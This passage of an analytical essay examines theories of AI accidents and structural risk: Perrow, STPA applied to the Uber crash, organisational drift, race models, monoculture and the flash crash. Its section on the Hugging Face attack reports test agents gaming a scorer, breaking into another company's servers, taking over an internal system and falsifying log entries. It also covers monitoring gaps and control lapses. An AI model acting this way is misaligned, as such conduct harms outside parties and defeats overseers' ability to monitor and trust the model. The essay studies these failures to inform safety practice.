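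Maas (2018) thought that many AI applications already met all of Perrow's conditions. By contrast, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, considered the AI models of the time complex but loosely coupled, because few products connected several models. They expected coupling to tighten as developers linked models to each other and to cars, credit cards and household devices.

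Bianchi and colleagues also added two factors to Perrow's. The first is availability. Few organisations can build a reactor, but almost anyone can run a language model, so accidents can happen in far more places. The second is incompleteness. Developers release AI systems that work only some of the time, which no one would accept of a nuclear plant. To reduce the risk, they suggest keeping coupling low. For example, a language model in a car could ask the driver to confirm before it operates the brakes, though the Patriot case suggests that this works only while drivers still read the question.

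Perrow's theory is hard to test. He offered no scale for complexity or coupling, so analysts place a system on the grid by judgement, and they often already know whether it has had an accident. Thirty years without an accident don't refute the theory either, because one could still happen later.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defines an accident as a failure of control, meaning that nothing kept the system within safe limits. This can happen without any part breaking. The legs, sensors and software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander all worked as specified, but NASA still lost the lander in 1999, most likely because the software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

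This definition is more hopeful than Perrow's. If an accident means that a necessary control was missing or inadequate, engineers can look for the gap beforehand and close it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this tradition. Kroll and colleagues use it to criticise how developers test models. A score for accuracy, bias or "alignment" describes one component, so a good score can't establish that a hospital or road that uses the component is safe.

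Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), has four steps. The 2018 Uber crash, which killed a woman pushing a bicycle across an Arizona road, is a good worked example because US crash investigators documented it in detail.

The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The main loss here is someone on the road being killed or injured. A hazard is a state of the system itself, such as the car moving towards a person too fast to stop in time. Uber could control the car's speed and braking, but not who crossed the road at night.

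The next step is to draw the control structure, a map of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The driving software controlled the brakes and received data from cameras, radar and laser sensors. A safety driver, who relied on her own view of the road, could override the software. Uber's engineers configured the software, its managers set staffing and targets, and the state of Arizona permitted the tests.

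The third step is to go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which for the software's braking command look like this:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The car does not brake for a person away from a crossing |
| The command itself does harm | The car brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the car behind hits it |
| The timing is wrong | The car brakes only when the person is already in front of it |
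| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brake while the person is still in its path |

The last step is to look for causes. The sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and could not classify anyone away from a crossing as a pedestrian. Switching off the emergency brake ruled out the harmful braking in the table's second row, but it made a missing brake command more likely and left the safety driver to brake when the software didn't. The software gave the driver no warning, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and the driver was looking at her phone.

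Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues see her as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. People who supervise a machine that almost always works tend to stop paying attention, so designers should expect this. The analysis leads to requirements such as "brake for any object in the car's path, whatever it is" and "never disable a control until another one covers the same hazard", neither of which depends on the software getting better at recognising pedestrians.

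The results of STPA depend on how well the analyst lists the possible losses. The method works well for a car, which has one purpose. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has millions of uses, many of them unknown to its developer, and whose control structure includes every office that receives a letter it wrote. Unlike the fault trees of older safety engineering, STPA also gives no probabilities, so a company can't use it to decide which of a hundred gaps to close first.

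### Organisations that run dangerous systems safely

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some organisations seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. Crews on American aircraft carriers landed jets on a short, moving deck, often at night, with very few serious accidents. The researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, found similar records in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station. They called these high-reliability organisations.

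These organisations pay attention to small irregularities instead of getting used to them. Several people check the same thing independently, and staff report their own mistakes because managers don't punish them for doing so. The Berkeley group thought such organisations had also solved Perrow's management problem. In quiet periods orders come from the top, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing.

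Perrow replied that these were mostly not the systems he had in mind. A pilot who misses the deck can circle and try again, and controllers can keep planes on the ground, so both systems are more loosely coupled than a reactor during a fault. He also doubted that leaders would reliably put safety ahead of output, or that organisations would learn much from errors that embarrass powerful people.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of America's nuclear forces. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators were running a training tape of a missile launch just as a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported an attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory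 explained this record better.

Leveson thinks both camps confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification. The lander's software was reliable in this sense, even though it destroyed the lander.

AI companies lack much of what made the carriers safe. A deck crew repeats the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, but a leading AI laboratory may replace its best model within months. Maas adds that for some AI systems it is unclear what would count as a near miss, so there may be little to learn from before a real accident. Kroll and colleagues warn against trying to install a safety culture as if it were software. They argue that permission to raise a concern isn't enough unless the organisation has agreed in advance which concerns will stop the work.

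### How careful organisations drift into danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying. She found that each time a shuttle came home with damaged seals, the damage looked a little more acceptable, until flying with it was routine. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and found little sign of people knowingly risking lives.

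In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing may be happening at AI companies. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on organisations and explain them using three disasters.

The Challenger disaster illustrates two of the mechanisms, production pressure and false assurance from past success. The launch was behind schedule, and engineers who feared the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Past success also counted for much more than it should have. The programme had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight without losing a shuttle, but even if every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe ones in a row would have been about 38%.

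Three Mile Island is an example of structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. For years, operators had handled small anomalies with workarounds that they seldom reported. The presidential commission on the accident blamed how the nuclear industry and its regulator had approached safety. Perrow's founding example can therefore also be read as evidence that better management would have helped, though Barkett and colleagues regard the two readings as complementary.

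The fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, comes from the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. A control system that relied on a single sensor pushed the planes' noses down, and the pilots couldn't stop it. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers had overruled objections from their own engineers.

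Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at the leading AI laboratories. The companies race to release models and treat a good test score or an uneventful release as evidence that the next model is safe. Safety researchers have left, saying publicly that the companies put products ahead of safety. The companies also write the safety policies meant to restrain them and judge their own compliance.

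The parallel is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. All three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that staff would leave and policies would be rewritten if a company were learning. They propose a test to tell learning from drift, which nobody has yet run. Changes to safety policy should follow new information about risks if a company is learning, and competitors' releases if it is drifting.

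Kroll and colleagues give a longer list of lessons that organisations keep failing to learn, including the dangers of constant rush, disliking bad news and passing responsibility down to operators. In one example, Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank changed the test's assumptions and collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions, because someone usually knew of the danger. This usefully corrects Perrow, but hindsight makes the argument look stronger than it is. Large organisations produce many warnings, and people rarely write about the ones that came to nothing.

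### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and commentators have used the case to support both sides of this debate. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had put the agents in separate, isolated environments. It had left out the safeguards that protect its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

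Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI; two work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research.

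According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of this activity, so the accident happened in testing rather than deployment. But the harm was a clear externality, because Hugging Face had no part in the test and had to deal with the break-in.

No one had told the agents to attack anybody. Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked, because they had wrongly inferred that it would check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's training had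 made such behaviour more likely by sometimes rewarding models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988. The worm was a student's experiment that got out of hand and disabled some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The shock led to the first emergency response team for computer security. On this view, complicated technology will produce accidents, and one that does little damage and that people can understand is a chance to learn. Perrow started from the same premise but concluded that society should redesign or abandon some technologies.

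Parts of the story fit his theory well. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. A safeguard also played a part, because the agents left their messages on an internal service that OpenAI had set up partly to limit their contact with the public internet.

Vivek Haldar, a software engineer, takes the opposite view in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blaming basic lapses in monitoring and systems engineering. He argues that someone should have been watching the network traffic in and out of the test environments, and that no agent should be able to alter the record of its own actions. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries, mostly small tests, in about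 7% of the transcripts they examined.

The dates are the strongest evidence for Haldar's side. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to the same kind of activity, and they advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. Staff repaired the system and restarted the cyber tests two days later. The leaders who handled that episode did not understand what the messages between agents meant. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

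OpenAI had more than six weeks to respond after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alarm, so this was hardly a case of tight coupling, even though events moved quickly once the agents were sharing their discoveries. It looks more like structural secrecy, because the people who had the warning weren't the ones with the authority to act on it. But a single episode can't establish that OpenAI had drifted in Vaughan's sense.

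In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that it already had software that monitors models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product made it over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. Both results suggest that ordinary controls would have helped a great deal, but they come from the company responsible, which improved its monitoring with hindsight. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the results because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

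The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) compares the OpenAI case with similar incidents reported by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. In every case, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Shared conditions like these are much easier to target for prevention than a freak coincidence. But the comparison includes no tests that met the same conditions and ended without incident, so it can't show how dangerous those conditions are.

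### Counting accidents

If AI accidents are inherent, they should increase in proportion to use, whereas preventable accidents should become less frequent per use as companies learn. The available counts can't yet establish which is happening. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the AI Incident Database gained 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. This public database relies heavily on press reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers went against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

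These numbers depend on what gets reported. Journalists report a chatbot's strange remark more readily than a wrongly refused benefit claim, and companies rarely publish near misses. A count may rise because there are more accidents, because AI is used more, or because people are more interested in its failures. Neither collection records how often AI systems ran without trouble.

Anthropic has provided a rare figure for how often such failures happen per run. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, so without the search none of these cases would have appeared in any database.

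Driverless cars have the best accident data, because companies can count crashes per mile. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles. Its cars had roughly 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. The company did the analysis itself, and the distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would probably have caused one or none over that distance. The comparison also doesn't show whether crashes are becoming rarer with experience, which would require comparable figures for successive years.

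There are good reasons to expect such a fall. Cars meet the same situations repeatedly, a crash usually stays local, and a lesson from one car can improve the whole fleet. Aviation improved in this way, and Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* partly credits the investigators who study each plane crash. The article notes that 2017 was the first year of the jet age without a death on a commercial passenger jet, but the first crash of a 737 MAX followed in 2018.

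Crash rates can also leave out accidents of the kind Perrow described. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars held up traffic at junctions. According to Waymo, the cars could handle a dark traffic light but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and so many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution.

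### Telling an inherent accident from a preventable one

An investigator can start by asking what people knew and how much time they had. An accident looks preventable if someone recognised the hazard and had the authority and time to act, and inherent if even a well-informed operator would have understood the situation too late. The attack on Hugging Face looks mostly preventable, while Three Mile Island is a less clear case.

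The missing control's effects on the rest of the system also matter. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably have cost OpenAI some money and produced false alarms. Emergency braking in the Uber car could have caused rear-end collisions. If every available fix creates a hazard about as bad as the one it removes, Perrow is right about that system, and the remaining options are to loosen its coupling or stop using the system.

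Outsiders seldom have the access needed to answer these questions. METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues saw more than a thousand transcripts, but their remit did not cover the events in training that came before the attack.

The most convincing evidence would be what happens after the repairs. If laboratories that monitor their agents have far fewer accidents per run than those that don't, the accidents were preventable. If accidents continue at about the same rate in new forms, they are closer to the kind Perrow described. Finding out will take many runs. If Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 is exact and the runs are independent, the company would need about 141,000 more runs without an incident to be 95% confident that it had even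 halved the rate, and the rate may well change whenever it tests a new model.

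## The structural view: competition and interdependence

On the structural view, relations between actors can cause harm even when nobody has failed. For example, the kind of monitoring that would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face takes money and time, so a laboratory that adopts it may fall behind one that doesn't. Safety engineers can usually find whoever runs a hospital or a test environment and suggest better controls, but nobody is in charge of the relation between two rival laboratories, or between ten banks that use the same model.

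Besides competition, the view covers interdependence, which can turn a local failure into a widespread one.

### Two laboratories

An invented example shows how competition can leave both sides worse off. Two laboratories, A and B, can each be careful or fast. The table gives A's profit first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| A is fast | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

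Each fast laboratory also does 3 units of harm to the public. If B is careful, A earns 10 by going fast and only 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 4 by going fast and 2 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both go fast and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 6 each by both being careful, and the public loses 6.

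Both laboratories would gain from an enforceable agreement to be careful. The public would gain too, but only because its interests happen to match theirs in this case. If each laboratory earned 7 instead of 4 when both were fast, they would prefer being fast together to being careful together and would have no reason to agree on care. Society as a whole would still be better off with care, which yields 12, than with speed, which yields 8 (14 for the laboratories minus the public's loss of 6).

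If the government charges each fast laboratory 3 for the harm to the public, joint speed in this second version brings each only 4, so an agreement on care becomes attractive again. The charge doesn't stop the race by itself, because going fast against a careful rival still brings 10 − 3 = 7, more than the 6 from staying careful. The laboratories therefore still need the agreement. A laboratory that speeds up also takes 4 from its careful rival, and a charge for public harm doesn't cover that loss.

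### A race with many teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a more general race. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

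A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

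s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its own safety level to s − Δ. Its payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, so it takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead.

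Applying the paper's formulas to an invented case with μ = 1.5 gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more knowledge of capabilities all make the race more dangerous. The effect of knowledge is the paper's most surprising result. The one exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

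The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit and that the race has a single finish. If precautions also make a product work better, or if laboratories keep overtaking each other for decades, the percentages mean little. The teams in the model also ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

### When restraint holds

Askell and colleagues looked at the same problem from the other side and asked when companies will develop AI responsibly in spite of competition. Let a be a company's payoff when both are careful, b when it alone is careful, c when it alone is fast, and d when both are fast. If p is its confidence that the other company will be careful, it should be careful too when

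pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Five factors therefore favour cooperation: more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain from care (a higher a), a smaller loss from being the only careful one (a higher b), less advantage from being the only fast one (a lower c) and a worse outcome when everyone is fast (a lower d).

With the two laboratories' payoffs of 6, 2, 10 and 4, the condition fails at any level of trust. Suppose that buyers avoid carelessly built products, so that going fast alone brings only 5 instead of 10. Being careful is then the better choice if each laboratory is more than two-thirds confident that the other will be careful. If a careful laboratory also gets 3 instead of 2 when the other goes fast, being more than 50% confident is enough.

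Trust depends partly on what companies reveal about themselves. This is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two papers are about different kinds of information. A company may be tempted to hurry if a published test score shows that its rival is close behind, but it can slow down more safely if an outside audit shows that the rival is keeping its promises.

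Repetition also helps to sustain the agreement. If the original game goes on indefinitely and each laboratory answers a breach by going fast for ever, breaking the agreement brings 10 once and 4 a round afterwards, instead of 6 every round. The laboratories will keep the agreement if they value each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once, since an early lead might decide the outcome.

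They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first to market, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies pay for most safety failures. Self-regulation has a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's programme, possibly because a government regulator can back it up with penalties.

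A company may also do better by coming second, since it can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Experts disagree about how hard cooperation would be. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant thought a little coordination could prevent acute disasters, because developers would want to avoid the backlash from an AI version of Three Mile Island. Another expected companies to release models even when they knew great harm was likely.

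### How much faster do rivals go?

Later models estimate the size of the effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories as they advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this transition takes 18 months when the laboratories race, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power used to develop more capable models would lengthen the transition to 69 months and reduce the probability to about 4%.

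The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not an estimate. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that share. The finding that rivalry for the commercial prize explains most of the speed therefore depends heavily on that assumption. If the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that share.

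Gan's comparisons between policies are more useful than the dates. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly follow. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each laboratory gains as much as before from hurrying. The audits could still reduce the risk by increasing work on safety. Even Gan's common rule maximises only the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out the losses of outsiders, as the deal between two laboratories did.

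*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It finds that firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A firm in such a market can be better off racing if it expects someone else to achieve AGI anyway.

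### Competition between countries

A government can impose a charge or a common rule on the laboratories within its borders, but no authority can easily do the same to governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would reduce the time and resources available for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. Officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind would be worse.

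*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also describes a prisoner's dilemma between states. It proposes that democracies open their markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. This would give developers that want to sell there less reason to rush, but would do little about military programmes.

Self-interest can also favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. As an illustration, suppose two countries face the laboratories' payoffs, and racing has a probability q of causing a disaster that leaves both at −20. A country that races against a careful rival then expects 10(1 − q) − 20q. This is less than the 6 it would get from joint restraint if q is above about 13%.

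If a rival will race anyway, a country gains from holding back only if doing so makes the disaster less likely, and one country's restraint may not reduce the risk much. The result also depends on what leaders believe about q. Two governments with the same interests could still race if one thought the danger was 2% and the other could not convince it that the danger was higher.

### Failures that spread

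Interdependence can cause harm even if no one is competing. In a cascade, one failure sets off others. If each failure causes r more on average, and r is below 1, a single failure leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Once r passes 1, failures can multiply until they have spread through most of the system. A few extra connections therefore matter much more in a system already near that threshold than in a loosely connected one. *Lessons from Complex Systems Science for AI Governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI's links with critical infrastructure and recommends acting before anyone can be sure where the threshold is.

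Sensible decisions can also add up to a bad result without any initial failure. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and no single part explains it. In one of their scenarios, software agents trade power on an electricity grid and may all move in the same direction.

Suppose 10,000 households have agents that charge their cars at 5 kilowatts in the cheapest hour of the night. If all the agents pick 3 a.m., they add 50 megawatts of demand at once. Electricity at that hour may then no longer be cheap, and the load may not even be safe for the local network, although each agent did what its owner wanted. Spreading the charging over five hours would add only 10 megawatts at a time.

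*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' aims. Agents with the same aim may fail to coordinate, like the chargers. Agents with different aims may end up in conflict. Agents may also cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by jointly keeping prices high, a possibility that Darius and colleagues also include in their grid scenario. Such scenarios show how a harm could arise but not how often it would.

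### Ten firms and one model

In a monoculture, many actors rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide. Suppose that each of ten firms has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure on a given day. If the firms use unrelated systems, all ten are very unlikely to fail on the same day, but if they all use one model that fails for every firm at once, the chance is 1%.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
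|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that two or more fail | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

A regulator inspecting the firms one at a time would find the same 1% in both cases. ProMarket's *Artificial Intelligence* page includes an argument that AI governance should learn from finance after the 2007 crisis and look at how good agents can still produce bad systems.

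If the damage from each failure simply adds up, a shared model causes the same average loss as independent systems and has more days without a failure. Sharing is worse when simultaneous failures do more damage than separate ones, for example because customers of one failed bank can normally turn to another. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected loss is 0.109 with independent systems and 1 with the shared model. The shared model would then have to be about nine times as reliable to be equally safe. It might be, since ten firms can test one shared model more thoroughly than ten separate ones.

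Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it never breaks down and is more accurate than what each firm used before.

In an invented case that fits their result, two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's staff recognise the outstanding applicant 70% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A program ranks her first 90% of the time and last otherwise, and if both firms use it, both pass her over when it ranks her last. One of the firms hires her 91% of the time if both rely on their staff (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7), and 90% of the time if both use the program.

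Each firm nevertheless gains by switching to the program. Switching raises its chance of getting her from 45.5% to 58.5% if its rival keeps human reviewers, and from 38.5% to 45% if the rival has already switched. Both firms therefore switch and end up worse off than they started, which is another prisoner's dilemma. The loss is tiny, and it would disappear if human reviewers shared the same prejudices, as they often do.

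### The flash crash

The stock-market crash of May 2010 is the best-documented case of automated systems making each other's behaviour worse. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. The program aimed to sell contracts at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

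High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Many other traders withdrew as prices fell, leaving few buyers. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

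The order of events is fairly clear, but the cause is still disputed. The exchange's operator denied that the fund's sales had caused the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) concluded that high-frequency traders didn't start it but made it worse. In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by placing large orders that he never meant to carry out. He pleaded guilty the next year, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash.

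The crash was a cascade rather than the result of a monoculture, because the firms used different programs and the damage came from how these reacted to each other. The programs followed much simpler rules than today's AI agents do, so we can't infer from the crash how often agents would cause something similar. But it suggests that a little slack can help a great deal, since the recovery began after a pause of only five seconds.

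### Kilian's framework

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) combines competition and interdependence in a wider theory that sorts structural risks by what comes first in the causal chain.

Existing social conditions sometimes make an AI system more dangerous. For example, competition may lead a company to release a model before testing it properly. Kilian's main example is programmers' custom of publishing their work. Once a developer has released a model in full, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. In Gan's model, by contrast, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan admits that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. Openness could therefore slow the race among laboratories and still give more people access to dangerous tools.

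In other cases the AI system changes the society around it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hide some of its weapons well enough that they would survive an attack. If AI made a government's hidden missiles easier to find, or if the government merely suspected that it had, the government might keep its forces on higher alert or feel pressure to strike first. This could happen even if the AI worked perfectly and no one used it in an attack.

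Kilian's remaining category is the harmful feedback loop. China has removed barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted exports of advanced chips, which encouraged both a black market and China's own chip industry. Each side can describe its latest step as a response to the other's. Kilian traces all three categories to trust, power and incentives, which operate at every level from individuals to states.

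The categories overlap, and Kilian calls deciding what came first a chicken-and-egg problem. The framework is most useful as a checklist. An analyst who has considered only how a model might fail can use it to ask who will feel pressure to copy the model and what they will do next.

### Can "structural" explain anything?

The obvious objection to the structural view is that it can explain any outcome. If laboratories race, the explanation is competition, and if they cooperate, it is fear of a shared disaster. Kilian partly concedes the point, writing that structural risks are hard to separate and that measuring them is at best imprecise. The paper's diagram of causes and effects shows some factors raising others and some lowering them, but not by how much, so it is compatible with almost any history.

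The narrower models can be tested against evidence. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about public capabilities, a leading laboratory should take fewer precautions as the runner-up gets closer. Records of how long laboratories test their models could contradict this, provided that researchers accounted for other reasons for shorter tests, such as better tools. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows that race behaviour can also be studied experimentally. However, the result in its title is about the team that is behind, not the leader, and an idealised game is weak evidence about companies with customers, lawyers and regulators.

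Monoculture is easier to test, because researchers can give many models the same questions and count how often they fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is good evidence that buying from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. The resulting harm depends on how many organisations rely on the models and whether those organisations have a fallback.

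Claims about cascades are harder to check, because r is difficult to observe until something fails. Operators can estimate it by deliberately switching off one component and counting how many others stop, but they can hardly do that with an entire financial system.

Kilian proposes an index that could make the broader theory testable. It would score countries on the spread of AI, its use in business and defence, AI policy and dependence on AI. To test the theory, researchers would have to fix the weights in advance and then check whether countries with high scores later suffered more failures than lower-scoring countries that used just as much AI. If they didn't, the index would measure little more than how much AI a country uses.

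## The institutional view: how AI use could destabilise politics

People who take the institutional view start from particular institutions, such as a benefits office, an electoral commission or a court, and ask how widespread AI use would change the way each one works. An index that scores whole countries can't show which institution would fail first.

Political destabilisation here means a lasting fall in a country's ability to reach decisions that people accept and to carry them out. It has four observable signs:

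- The state loses capacity, so backlogs grow and laws go unenforced.
- Losing candidates and their voters refuse to accept results.
- Riots or political violence become more common.
- Checks on rulers weaken, for example when ministers ignore court orders and nothing happens to them.

Protests and lawsuits over elections also occur in healthy democracies, so only a lasting rise above a country's usual level would be evidence of destabilisation. Showing that AI caused the rise would be even harder.

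### Government as a loop

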